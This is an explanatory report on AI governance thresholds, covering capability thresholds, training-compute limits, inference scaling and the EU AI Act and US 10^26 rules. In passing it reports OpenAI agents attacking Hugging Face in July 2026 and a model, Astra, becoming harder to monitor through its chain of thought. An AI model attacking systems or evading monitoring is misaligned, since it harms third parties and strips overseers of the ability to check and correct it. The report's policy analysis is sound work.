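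Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed with many of the findings but said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was speeding up the work. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that he promised a report on where the company stood relative to its policy. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* notes that METR had found that Anthropic's public August risk report understated the acceleration. Anthropic also redacted parts of METR's findings, so outsiders can't fully check either side.

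### Whether a threshold defined by harm lasts longer

A defender of these frameworks could reply that the tests are the problem and that the thresholds have held up well. OpenAI's framework was 32 months old when the company announced its rewrite, while METR's enlarged suite lasted about three months before METR had to warn against relying on its highest readings. A threshold that describes a kind of harm does not need to change when models start to reason at length or work as agents. Testers can use a new measurement to check whether a model has reached the same threshold.

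METR rejected all three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol but still concluded that the model was below Critical for self-improvement. It based this conclusion on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied, and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. The judgement was reasonable, but a long-term trend is least informative when a model departs from it, which is when the threshold matters most. OpenAI had to approve METR's post before publication, although METR says it did not change any of its conclusions in response.

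The definition outlasts the test, but it constrains a company much less while no good test exists. Someone then has to judge whether a model meets the definition, and the company whose product is at stake usually makes that judgement or holds the evidence for it. The disagreement over Anthropic's threshold arose for the same reason. Nobody disputed that research had sped up, but people disagreed about how much and whether the speedup counted as dramatic.

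Definitions like OpenAI's also don't specify how much computation, time and help the model may have. Goemans and colleagues favour defining thresholds by what an actor with given resources could get out of a model over a given period. Testers would then know which budget to use, and the company could raise it as computing became cheaper.

They accept the objection that the underlying model still limits what users can achieve, and want to supplement model tests rather than replace them. They also concede that developers can't anticipate everything. For example, a government may hold secret data on software vulnerabilities that no company can include in its tests. Earlier research they cite found that specialised data can improve a model as much as a thousandfold increase in pretraining compute would.

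## Training-compute thresholds after inference scaling

A capability threshold works only if someone can judge what a model can do. Lawmakers have often preferred thresholds based on the FLOP used in training, which require no such judgement. The European Union's AI Act puts extra duties on developers of models above 10^25 FLOP, and a 2023 US executive order, since revoked, required reports on models above 10^26.

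### Why regulators chose training compute

Training-compute thresholds rest on scaling laws, the finding that a language model's prediction errors shrink predictably as developers train it with more computation. Models that predict better also tend to be more capable, and more capable models can do more harm when people misuse them or they fail. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) defends the thresholds on this basis, but calls compute a "very crude proxy for risk" because each of these relationships is only approximate.

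Compute also has practical advantages over a capability test. A developer can estimate it before training starts, from the planned size of the model and the amount of data. An Nvidia A100, a common AI chip, performs about 1.9×10^20 FLOP in a week at full speed. A run of 10^25 FLOP would occupy about 4,000 of them for three months, and the company renting out the chips could confirm that usage without seeing the data or the code. Heim and Koessler estimate that 10^25 FLOP costs about $7 million and 10^26 about $70 million, which is too much for most universities and start-ups.

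They wanted the threshold to be only a first filter. Models above it would undergo tests, and the results would determine which safeguards the models needed. Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues take the same view in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (2025), though Heim also co-wrote it. They add that any law with a compute threshold needs a way to update the number.

Outside verification has been proposed but not yet put into practice. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) found that the European and American rules relied on figures companies reported themselves, with no independent technical way to check them.

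In a paper from August 2024, a month before OpenAI released o1, Heim and Koessler accepted that the link between compute and risk might weaken, but they expected this to happen gradually.

### Capable models below the line, ordinary models above it

A fixed training-compute threshold can miss capable models as developers learn to get more out of each FLOP. It can also start to cover ordinary models as chips get cheaper. Heim and Koessler cite an estimate that the computation a dollar buys doubles every 2.1 years. At that rate, the $7 million run would cost $3.5 million after about two years and less than $1 million after six. A rule written for a few rich laboratories would then also cover small companies whose models are far behind the best.

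Raising the compute threshold spares small companies but exempts more of the capable models, and lowering it does the reverse. *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*, an essay from autumn 2024, made this trade-off its main objection. It noted that within 18 months of GPT-4's release, models with only 8 billion parameters matched the original GPT-4 on key benchmarks.

Lawmakers can add a cost condition to a compute threshold so that it doesn't cover more models as chips get cheaper. A California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, for example, would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. But a cost condition doesn't help regulate capable models below the threshold, which have become more common because of reasoning models.

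### What reasoning training adds

An improvement with a compute-equivalent gain of 2 gets the same result with half the compute, as Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* explains. In *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*, Epoch AI, a research organisation that estimates how much computation goes into AI models, asked how much more pretraining GPT-4o would have needed to match o1. On three tests of science and mathematics, early reasoning models showed a gain of about 10.

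For example, a model trained with 4×10^24 FLOP that gains a factor of 10 from reasoning would match one trained with 4×10^25 FLOP on tests like these. Even if the reasoning training added a tenth to its compute, the total would be 4.4×10^24 FLOP, less than half the European limit. These numbers are invented, but real models of this size exist. Epoch AI estimates that gpt-oss-120b, a reasoning model that OpenAI released for anyone to download, was trained with 4.9×10^24 FLOP.

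The factor of 10 comes from tests with checkable answers, where reasoning helps most, and it would probably be smaller for most other work. It also combines the effects of o1's extra training and of its writing more before answering.

Epoch AI and writers from Google DeepMind's policy newsletter argued in a joint 2025 article that a simple sum of training compute has three problems. The first is that some FLOP improve a model more than others. o1 scored 77% on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, compared with 48% for GPT-4o, and 95% on the hardest problems in a mathematics test, compared with 50%. They estimate that o1's reasoning training took less than 10% of the compute used to pretrain GPT-4o, though they are not certain that OpenAI built o1 on GPT-4o. Spending the same compute on more pretraining would hardly have changed the scores.

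Heim and Koessler had partly allowed for this. They cited estimates that improvements after pretraining could be worth 5 to 20 times more training compute, so a tenfold gain was within their range. They still advised regulators to count only pretraining compute, partly because later training stages usually added about 1% to the total and rarely more than 14%. That premise held for 11 months, until xAI released a chart suggesting that Grok 4 used about as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining.

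### Computation spent on other models

The second problem described in the joint article is that some computation improves a model but isn't counted in its training total. In distillation, a small "student" model learns to imitate a larger "teacher". An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of its teacher's abilities with 3% of the training compute. A rule that counts only the student's training would miss most of the computation used to produce it. Meta distilled the smaller Llama 4 models from a much larger one called Behemoth.

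Adding the teacher's full compute to each student's total would put even tiny models above the threshold, and one teacher can train dozens of them. A regulator could instead divide the teacher's compute among its students, but there is no obvious rule for doing so.

Models also write training data for other models. For Microsoft's phi-4, generating this data took about a quarter of the pretraining compute. The European rules count the compute used to generate such data, but the American order did not. Neither clearly covers newer practices, such as using models to build training environments with tools, tasks and scoring rubrics, as Kimi K2's developers did. The totals also leave out compute used for reward models, although OpenAI's researchers partly credited these models for a gold-medal score at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad.

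The third problem is that tools such as web search and code editors make a deployed model more capable without further training. Regulators can respond to more efficient pretraining by adjusting the threshold periodically. That doesn't work when the stages of training change, because nobody knows how much a FLOP in one stage adds to capability compared with a FLOP in another.

### How fast algorithms improve

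Even without reasoning models, the compute needed for a given level of ability falls every year as researchers find better methods. If it falls by a factor of *g* each year, the number of years until a tenth of the compute is enough is

*t* = log 10 / log *g*

If training efficiency improves threefold each year, a model that once needed 10^26 FLOP would need only 10^25 after about 2.1 years. With a sixfold improvement each year, it would take about 1.3 years. These rates are illustrative, and published estimates vary far more. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) gives a range of 3 to 60 times a year.

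Three estimates in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* are near the bottom of this range. Epoch AI estimated that the required compute halves every eight months. In 2025, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, guessed that algorithmic progress was about fourfold a year. Gundlach and colleagues got about threefold by tracking the prices of open models and removing the effect of cheaper hardware. The highest estimate is from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, which is based on the models that reached each level of ability with the least training compute so far.

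| Estimate | Improvement per year | Time until 10^25 FLOP does the work of 10^26 |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | 2.8-fold | 27 months |
| Gundlach and colleagues | 3-fold | 25 months |
| Amodei | 4-fold | 20 months |
| MIRI | 60-fold | 7 months |

The highest figure is probably too high for this purpose. A reader in the LessWrong discussion of MIRI's estimate objected that developers increasingly tune models to the benchmarks and that test questions leak into training data. The post's author accepted both points as important limitations. Newer models also tend to be trained to reason, so some of the apparent reduction in training compute may reflect inference compute that the estimate leaves out. Multiplying the 60-fold rate by a further factor of 10 for reasoning would count part of the same gain twice.

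Algorithmic efficiency may also not improve at a steady yearly rate. *Linkpost on the origins of algorithmic progress in AI* describes experiments in which two changes accounted for 91% of the efficiency gains up to 2025: the move from an older design to the transformer, and a better balance between model size and amount of data. Both changes help large models much more than small ones, so developers working far below the threshold may have gained less from better algorithms than the averages suggest, although they can also catch up through distillation.

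Ordinary progress is threefold a year, so the factor of 10 from reasoning training equals about two years of it. Heim and Koessler were therefore wrong to expect only gradual change, but a regulator who had planned for two years of drift would have had about the right margin.

### Ord's two uses of inference

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, argued that if developers put most of their additional compute into inference, the effects would depend on whether they used it to serve customers or to train the next model. He first published the argument with Forethought in February 2025 as *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, then revised it that October for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) as *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*.

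For inference in deployment, the first version offers a rule of thumb:

effective orders of magnitude = orders of magnitude of pretraining + 0.7 × orders of magnitude of extra inference

A model trained with 10^24 FLOP and run with 10,000 times the usual inference, or four orders of magnitude more, would score 24 + 0.7 × 4 = 26.8. It would perform roughly like a model trained with 10^27 FLOP, which is a hundred times the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP, even though its own training compute is only a tenth of that threshold.

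Ord also sees some benefits in this scenario. If each task takes 100 times more computation, the same chips can run only a hundredth as many copies of a new model. The first systems to match people at a job might cost more than the people, which would give researchers and governments time to study them. But someone who wants help with a single weapon needs only a few good answers and can afford to pay a lot for each.

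Lawmakers could try to add inference compute to the training total. Forethought's version includes the objection that the present rules regulate "dangerous objects, not dangerous uses of objects". If inference counted, the same model could be legal for one customer and over the threshold for another who ran it longer.

Ord suggests instead that the rules cover any model above 10^26 FLOP of pretraining, and any model above a lower threshold, perhaps 10^24, if its developer trained it to use long reasoning. This would cover the 4×10^24 model from the earlier example. It would also cover many harmless models, since most developers now train their models to reason. The reasoning criterion is also less clear-cut than a compute threshold.

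The outcome is different when developers use inference during training. They could let a model reason at length, train a new model to give the same answers without the reasoning, and repeat the process. Google DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned Go this way. Its network proposed moves, a search through thousands of possible continuations improved on them, and the network then learned to predict the improved moves. After 40 days of training, its rating was 5,185 with the search and 3,055 without it. The best human players are rated in the low 3,000s, so the network had learned enough from the search to play at a professional level without it.

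Ord is unsure whether this would work for language models, because most of their tasks have no equivalent of winning a game. If it did, the computation would count as training and put the model above the European threshold. Regulators might still learn about the model late, because on Ord's reading the Act's duties begin only when a company puts the model on the European market. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) cites a legal analysis concluding that the Act also covers most internal use. The July attack on Hugging Face shows why coverage of internal use matters, because it came from an unreleased model. Ord proposes requiring companies to disclose what their current systems can do and how they plan to improve them.

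In the February version of his argument, Ord warned that inference scaling "threatens to break" the use of training thresholds. In the October version, he wrote more mildly that it complicates them. He added that the most capable models would probably still need a lot of training compute, because they benefit from longer reasoning too.

### How far inference can replace training

Fernando Ruiloba Portilla, a fellow with MIRI's governance team, tested Ord's argument against public benchmark results in August 2026. His conclusion is not necessarily MIRI's. The question is particularly important to MIRI because it proposes an international ban on training runs above 10^24 FLOP, with a separate, lower limit for the stages after pretraining. A ban may fail completely if it misses a single model, while a threshold that only triggers testing would leave that model without some tests.

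Ruiloba Portilla (2026), in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, grouped models by training compute and compared how many tokens each group needed to score 70% on GPQA Diamond. Models trained with ten times less compute needed 1.6 million tokens, compared with 111,300 for the group above them. He describes this difference as 1.4 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 25, but the two counts differ by a factor of only 14, or about 1.2 orders of magnitude. Both figures are within the 1 to 2 orders of magnitude that Epoch AI's researchers had estimated earlier.

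Ruiloba Portilla's rate is almost the same as Ord's. If saving one order of magnitude of training compute takes 1.4 orders of magnitude of inference compute, then each order of magnitude of inference is worth 1/1.4, or about 0.7, of training. But Ord's example works only if this rate holds across four orders of magnitude, and Ruiloba Portilla found that scores stop rising well before that. In every half-year of data, the gains from additional tokens shrank and then disappeared, and models with more training compute scored higher at any given number of tokens.

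He also compared two OpenAI models released on the same day, one with nine times the training compute of the other. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, the larger model gained about five times as much from each additional token. On an easier test of using tools to help customers, the smaller one gained more. Two models are too few to establish a pattern, but if this one holds, long reasoning widens the gap between large and small models on hard tasks, and training compute remains a useful guide to which models could do the most harm.

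This evidence weakens Ord's example, but it does not cover the most dangerous cases. The data come mostly from exam-like tests in science and mathematics and leave out repeated sampling, which an attacker could use. In the UK AI Security Institute's cybersecurity exercises, models' performance was still improving at 50 million tokens. The point at which additional tokens stop helping has also risen on most of the tests Ruiloba Portilla examined.

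He finds Ord's other scenario, in which companies repeatedly train new models on the long reasoning of earlier ones, harder to dismiss. The cost of running a standard set of benchmarks at a given level of ability has fallen by a median factor of 73 a year, so producing that reasoning is becoming cheap. He can't tell from public data whether companies are doing this.

### GPT-5 and the case for a filter

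GPT-5 is the clearest sign that training compute no longer ranks the best models correctly. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concludes that GPT-5 was probably the first main GPT model to use less training compute than its predecessor, because OpenAI had concentrated on post-training a smaller model. OpenAI has not published the figures. Each earlier generation was about a hundred times larger than the one before, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, and on that pattern GPT-5 would have needed about 10^27 FLOP.

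In October 2024, Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* defended thresholds and proposed setting one above GPT-4 and below the compute expected for GPT-5. Regulators would raise it if the models above it proved harmless. GPT-5 used much less training compute than expected, so a threshold based on that forecast could have missed it. If regulators had later raised the threshold to just below GPT-4.5, they would have tested GPT-4.5 but not GPT-5, the stronger model. Epoch AI thought that GPT-6 would probably use more compute again, but regulators can't know in advance which generation will use less.

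Transformer's main argument doesn't depend on that forecast. Without a cheap way to choose which models to test, every developer would have to pay for tests of dangerous abilities, and start-ups could least afford them. Regulators might choose by number of users instead, but nobody knows that number until after release. The article also anticipated the problem with o1 and suggested covering any model as capable as those above the compute threshold, which it called "a bit of a fudge". A company would have to test its model to find out whether this clause applied, so the threshold would save less money on testing.

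Epoch AI and its co-authors also do not reject thresholds. A company still knows how much compute it will use before training, and an auditor can check the amount afterwards. New dangerous abilities will probably continue to appear first in the most expensive models. These points support a low threshold that covers all the leading developers, supplemented by tests. They give little support to a high threshold meant to identify the single most dangerous model, or to a ban that treats every model below the threshold as safe.

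### Regulating inference directly

If a model's capability now depends on how people run it, regulators could try to supervise inference. Ansari's *Beyond Training*, published in September 2026, reviews 20 ways to do this, from counting each customer's tokens to switching off a running system. Ansari rates 15 of them as deployable because Anthropic, OpenAI, Google or Amazon already sells the underlying technology, but this doesn't mean that a regulator could rely on them. A second assessor checked seven of Ansari's ratings, and gave the same rating for five and a more cautious one for the other two.

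These measures would work best against an ordinary customer of a large provider. Companies already count reasoning tokens and identify accounts for billing, and they limit how fast each account can use the model. A customer who ran one task at 10,000 times the normal length would stand out, but one who split the work among many accounts or several providers would be harder to notice.

These measures work much less well when the organisation running the model is the one that needs supervising. Ansari considers 12 combinations of an adversary's role and resources. The best measure, cryptographically signing what an agent does with its tools, is adequate in five. None of the 20 measures is adequate against a well-resourced state that runs the model itself.

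The ratings don't cover people who download a model and run it on their own machines, since no provider can count their tokens or refuse them service. These users can also retrain the model to remove its built-in safeguards. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* estimates that it takes less than a year for frontier abilities to reach open models that run on a personal computer. Supervision of providers would therefore delay the spread of a dangerous ability more than prevent it.

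One of the 20 measures, reading the chain of thought, was already becoming less useful when Ansari's paper appeared. The paper rates it as deployable based on company documents from May 2026, but in the month the paper came out, OpenAI reported that Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor. Rules for inference would depend on assumptions about how models are designed, just as rules for training do.

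A simple numerical limit on inference compute would also be hard to set. Producing a token takes roughly two floating-point operations (FLOP) for each parameter the model uses. For a model that uses 100 billion parameters, one of the AI Security Institute's 50-million-token runs would take about 10^19 FLOP, a millionth of the European training threshold. A limit low enough to cover such a run would also cover a great deal of ordinary programming work.

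Barnett considers inference much harder to restrain than training, because training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips but running it takes only a few. He allows that dangerous amounts of inference might need large data centres, which governments could already be monitoring. The cybersecurity runs suggest that they wouldn't, since a single A100 at full speed performs 10^19 FLOP in about nine hours. Real speeds are lower, and a model of that size needs several chips to hold it, but a small company could own enough of them.

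## The EU AI Act and general-purpose models

Two paradigm shifts in AI affected the European Union's AI Act within two years. The first, ChatGPT, appeared while the EU's institutions were still negotiating the text, and the negotiators added a new chapter in response. The second, o1, appeared three months after the institutions adopted the Act. The negotiators could not foresee o1, but they gave the European Commission, the EU's executive body, several ways to adjust the law later. By December 2026, the Commission had made little use of the most important ones.

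### A law organised by use

The Commission proposed the Act in April 2021. According to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), the proposal sorted AI systems into unacceptable, high and limited risk. A system's risk level depended mostly on its purpose. In the final law, for example, a program that screens job applicants or rates borrowers is high-risk, and its maker must meet requirements on data, documentation and human oversight.

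This scheme depended on the maker of a system knowing its purpose. The developer of a language model often doesn't, because one customer may use it to draft letters and another to rank job applicants. An article on Mondaq, a website that publishes law firms' notes, compares such a model to a jet engine that others can build into civilian or military machines. The model may be dangerous before anyone knows how it will be used.

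Large language models existed in 2021, but few people outside the industry used one until OpenAI released ChatGPT, 19 months after the proposal. The Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, added a chapter on general-purpose AI models before they adopted the Act in June 2024. The timing suggests that ChatGPT was the main reason, though legislators had some warning from earlier models.

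The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) summarise what the chapter requires. Every developer of a general-purpose model has to document it, give information to companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Developers of models with "systemic risk", the most advanced ones, also have to evaluate their models, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models against cyberattacks. Developers of open-source models can skip some of the documentation unless the model has systemic risk.

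| Step | Date | Months after ChatGPT | Months after o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The EU adopts the Act | June 2024 | 19 | 3 before |
| Duties apply to new general-purpose models | August 2025 | 33 | 11 |
| The Commission can enforce them | August 2026 | 45 | 23 |
| Duties apply to models sold before August 2025 | August 2027 | 57 | 35 |

Nineteen months is quick for a law that covers 27 countries. It helped that the text was still open, since an Act already in force would have needed a new proposal. The duties took much longer to come into effect. By the last date in the table, which comes from EUbusiness' *Brussels publishes guidelines for providers of general purpose AI models*, developers will probably have withdrawn many of the models that prompted the chapter. The Commission also could not yet fine anyone when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. Its enforcement powers began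 only days after the attack became public, as Soares (2026) reported in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*.

### How the law identifies the most advanced models

Under Article 51 of the Act, a model has systemic risk if it has "high impact capabilities". Recital 111, part of the explanatory text before the articles, defines these as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The law presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has these capabilities, so compute is only evidence of capability. Under the recital, this "initial threshold" should change as algorithms and hardware improve.

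The definition changes as the most advanced models improve, but the numerical threshold stays the same until someone updates it. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, for example, is below the threshold. It is also well behind the best models of late 2026, so the law excludes it by design. The European Commission's Q&A *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that the list of covered models may change as the state of the art advances and society adapts.

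That reasoning works better for some dangers than for others. Defenders can fix the software weaknesses that a given model can find, but a model that gives useful help with a biological weapon remains about as dangerous after stronger models appear. Under a relative definition, its developer's case for leaving the regime still gets stronger every year. OpenAI's capability thresholds avoid this problem because they describe a fixed kind of harm.

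The presumption was based on the idea that training compute could identify the most advanced models, which became less true with o1. The Act still works better than a rule that counts only pretraining would, because its compute total includes everything developers do to enhance a model before deployment. A long run of RLVR counts in full, but the compute customers use for inference does not count.

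### Exceptions, designations and delegated acts

A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the condition, or of learning that it will. The law firm Pinsent Masons points out that the Act expects developers to know in advance, because training takes considerable planning. Under Article 52, the developer can argue in the notification that its model "exceptionally" presents no systemic risk. DLA Piper's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) says this argument can draw on the model's capabilities. The developer carries the burden of proof, and if the Commission is not convinced, the duties still apply.

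This route helps a developer that used a lot of compute on a model that isn't very capable. Reasoning models raise the opposite problem, because they can be capable and still fall below the threshold. The Commission can designate such a model as having systemic risk if it finds that the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. It can do this on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists.

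Annex XIII of the Act lists criteria for this decision. Recital 111 gives examples, including the number of users, the quality or size of the training data, the model's level of autonomy and the tools it can use. A count of training FLOP captures autonomy and tools worst, so these criteria already give a regulator grounds to cover an unusually capable agent. The developer can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons.

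The Commission can also change the 10^25 figure through a delegated act, a rule it adopts under powers granted by an existing law. The Parliament or the Council can block such a rule, but neither has to pass a new statute. Article 51 requires the Commission to adopt delegated acts when they are necessary to reflect the state of the art. The Commission can also use delegated acts to add benchmarks and revise the criteria in Annex XIII.

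Article 51 gives algorithmic improvements and more efficient hardware as examples of developments that might call for changing the compute threshold. Algorithmic improvements are a reason to lower it and more efficient hardware is a reason to raise it, so the Commission would need to combine any change with benchmarks or designations.

### Why 10^25 has not moved

In late November 2026, the Commission's online text of Article 51 still set the threshold at 10^25, and by December there was no public sign that the Commission had designated a model below it. In February 2026, *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported on an internal document in which the Commission had "de-prioritized" several implementing rules for the year, including the criteria for designating models with systemic risk.

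Meanwhile, the number of models above the threshold has grown. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu, a website that follows the law, a handful of models exceeded 10^25 FLOP when the Act passed, and estimates suggest that hundreds will within a few years. The website notes that part of the Code of Practice, the Commission-backed guide to complying with the Act, assumes that only about 5 to 15 companies have systemic-risk duties. These figures are rough and show the direction of growth better than its speed.

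Steady progress would have produced this growth even without reasoning models, because developers have larger budgets and cheaper chips. The paradigm shift causes the other error, in which capable models fall outside the presumption. Pinsent Masons cited the arrival of DeepSeek as a development that affects the threshold. But the danger is still limited for a law aimed at the most advanced models, because the leading developers use enough training compute to stay above the 10^25 threshold. Even GPT-5 probably exceeded it.

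Leaving the threshold unchanged is therefore defensible for now, but it burdens smaller companies, which must notify the Commission and then argue that their models are exceptions. This procedure suits a few exceptions but will work badly if most models above the threshold are exceptions.

Postponing the designation criteria is harder to defend. In principle, a model below 10^25 FLOP is covered if it has high-impact capabilities, with or without a designation, but a developer can't easily tell whether its model qualifies unless the Commission specifies a test. Without one, the compute presumption decides nearly every case, although the legislators meant it to be one indicator among several. By December 2026, 27 months after o1, the Commission had neither changed the compute threshold nor specified a test.

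The EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, has defended the Act's ability to keep up, pointing out that its rules cover a model's whole life cycle and that the Commission can draw on a scientific panel of 60 experts (Arab48, *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي*, 2026). Both help the Commission supervise companies the law already covers, but they help less with a company that believes it is outside the systemic-risk rules and never notifies anyone.

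### Smaller thresholds in the guidelines

The Commission's July 2025 guidelines address what counts as a general-purpose model at all. The Act defines one by its ability to perform a wide range of tasks competently. The Commission thought it impractical to list those tasks and looked for a test that small companies could apply cheaply. Under its test, a model qualifies if it was trained with more than 10^23 FLOP and can generate text, speech, or images or video from text.

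The number comes from a passage in the Act that treats models with at least a billion parameters, trained on a large amount of data, as general. Training takes roughly six operations for each parameter and each token. A billion-parameter model trained on *D* tokens therefore uses

6 × 10^9 × *D* FLOP

and reaches 10^23 after about 17 trillion tokens. That was a typical total for models of this size on large data sets when the Commission wrote the guidelines. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a comparison of the draft and final versions, shows that the Commission had first proposed 10^22. It raised the figure tenfold after deciding that the smaller models among its examples, which academics and non-profits had trained for research, were not representative of what the Act should cover.

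The 10^23 FLOP threshold has exceptions. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP only to transcribe speech is too narrow to count, and a model below the threshold counts if it is unusually versatile. The guidelines call compute an "imperfect proxy" and leave open a later switch to benchmarks. The Commission bases its enforcement on the guidelines, but they are not binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act with authority.

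Another threshold applies when one company modifies another's model. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*, the company becomes the provider of a new model if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. Its duties then cover only what it changed. If the original took 6×10^24 FLOP, a company would have to use more than 2×10^24 FLOP on further training for the rule to apply.

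A weakness of this rule is that reasoning training can greatly improve a model with little compute. If a company used a tenth of the original compute for reasoning training, which is the upper estimate for o1, it would use 6×10^23 FLOP in this example, far below the 2×10^24 FLOP it would need to become a provider. Retraining a model to remove its safeguards can take far less compute than that.

A company that doesn't know the original model's training compute has to use a fallback limit of a third of 10^23 FLOP for an ordinary general-purpose model, or a third of 10^25 FLOP for one with systemic risk. The company in the example would exceed the ordinary fallback limit, because 6×10^23 is about 18 times 3.3×10^22. The same modification can thus lead to different duties depending on what the company knows about the original model.

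The Commission promised to review the guidelines as technology and the market change, but there is no sign of a second edition. The publication page for the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) gives the date as 18 July 2025. A legal update on Mondaq mentions guidelines on general-purpose models from 18 July 2026, but that date is probably a mistake rather than a reference to a revised version.

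### The Code of Practice and the first inquiries

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice turns the Act's broad duties into specific measures. Independent experts wrote it, and the Commission published it on 10 July 2025, ten months after o1's release. Its transparency and copyright chapters are for all developers of general-purpose models, and its safety and security chapter is for those with systemic-risk models. Signing is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign still has to show that it complies with the Act. Soares reports that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed, that X signed only the safety chapter, and that Meta refused to sign.

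Much of the Code concerns how a company organises itself, which changes less than the technology does. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) interprets one such commitment, which requires a developer to assign four kinds of responsibility for systemic risk: overseeing it, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance. The people responsible must have enough staff, money, information and computing power. These requirements apply whether a model reasons in text or in looped layers. But the report came out 15 months after the Code, and its recommendations include a detailed checklist, so even a duty that stays the same can take a long time to become clear.

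The Commission began using its new powers in late August 2026. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets of requests for information. One covered safety, security, outside evaluations and monitoring of models after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training content. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that developers of systemic-risk models also received questions about their heavier duties.

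In November, the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more detail about their recent safety incidents. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) relays a report that the Commission also asked about frontier models becoming harder to monitor. OpenAI had disclosed in September that Astra had this problem. The Commission could raise it two months later without amending any rules, because the duty to assess and reduce systemic risks applies regardless of a model's design.

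Asking companies for information is easier than checking their answers. Uuk also describes an open letter in which civil society groups, researchers and two members of the European Parliament object that the most demanding duties depend on companies' own declarations. They want the EU to be able to verify claims about compute and test results itself.

### What the 2026 Omnibus postponed

The EU amended the Act with Regulation 2026/1744, the Digital Omnibus on AI, which entered into force on 27 July 2026. Its best-known effect was to delay the rules for high-risk uses such as recruitment and credit scoring from August 2026 to December 2027, and the rules for AI in products such as medical devices and toys from August 2027 to August 2028.

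The Omnibus left the main rules for general-purpose models unchanged. According to a summary on Mondaq, it neither suspended nor deferred their developers' duties, and Article 51 kept its threshold and its provision for delegated acts. The amendments expanded the role of the AI Office, the Commission department that supervises these models. It now has sole responsibility for most AI systems whose developer also built the underlying model, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, and for AI that forms part of the largest online platforms and search engines. The amendments also gave developers of generative systems already on the market until December 2026 to add machine-readable marks to AI-generated content.

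Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) traces the delay in the high-risk rules to late technical standards and to member states that were slow to set up national authorities, so the delay is not a case of depreciation. A harmonised standard translates a legal requirement into technical steps, and a company that follows it is presumed to comply with the law. The Commission asked Europe's standards bodies for standards on high-risk AI in May 2023. They missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and the first standard appeared only in October 2026.

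The official reasons for the delay concern missing preparations, though paradigm shifts could have contributed, since standards may be harder to write for a fast-changing technology. The release of o1 didn't weaken the case for checking a program that screens job applicants. The legislators chose fixed new dates, so another late standard won't automatically postpone the rules again.

General-purpose models have no harmonised standards either, and as of October 2026 the Commission had not asked for any. It points developers to the Code instead, although following the Code doesn't give them the presumption of compliance that harmonised standards would. The duties for general-purpose models, in the chapter that negotiators added last, have applied since August 2025, while the rules for high-risk uses, which were in the Commission's original proposal, will not apply until 80 months after that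 proposal.

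## The 10^26 line in United States law

The European Commission can change its 10^25 figure without a new statute. The American figure is ten times higher and went from a presidential order into three state laws unchanged, although legislators rewrote most of the text around it. The order ended for political reasons while its technical premise was still fairly sound. The states adopted the figure after o1 had already made training compute a weaker guide to what a model can do.

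### An order that ended with an election

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023, required companies to tell the federal government about their training plans, security and safety tests for any model trained using "a quantity of computing power greater than 10^26 integer or floating ...". Because the order counted integer (whole-number) operations as well as floating-point ones, a developer could not avoid the rule by switching number formats. The threshold was 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Both thresholds were provisional, because the order directed the Commerce Department to set the technical conditions and update them regularly.

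Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, and AGORA, a public database of AI laws and policies, now lists it as defunct in its entry *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*. The repeal probably wasn't a response to the paradigm shift that came with o1 four months earlier, because the Republican Party had promised it in its platform of July 2024, two months before o1. Few if any models had reached 10^26 when the order ended, and if the figure had been the problem, the administration could have changed it and kept the rest.

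The revocation also ended provisions unrelated to training compute. The order had told agencies to develop screening for purchases of synthetic DNA, and to require recipients of research funding to buy from suppliers that follow it (Federal Register, 2023). Screening a DNA order works the same way whether the customer got help from a reasoning model, an older chatbot or a textbook, so these provisions were not out of date when they lost their legal basis on the same day as the reporting rule.

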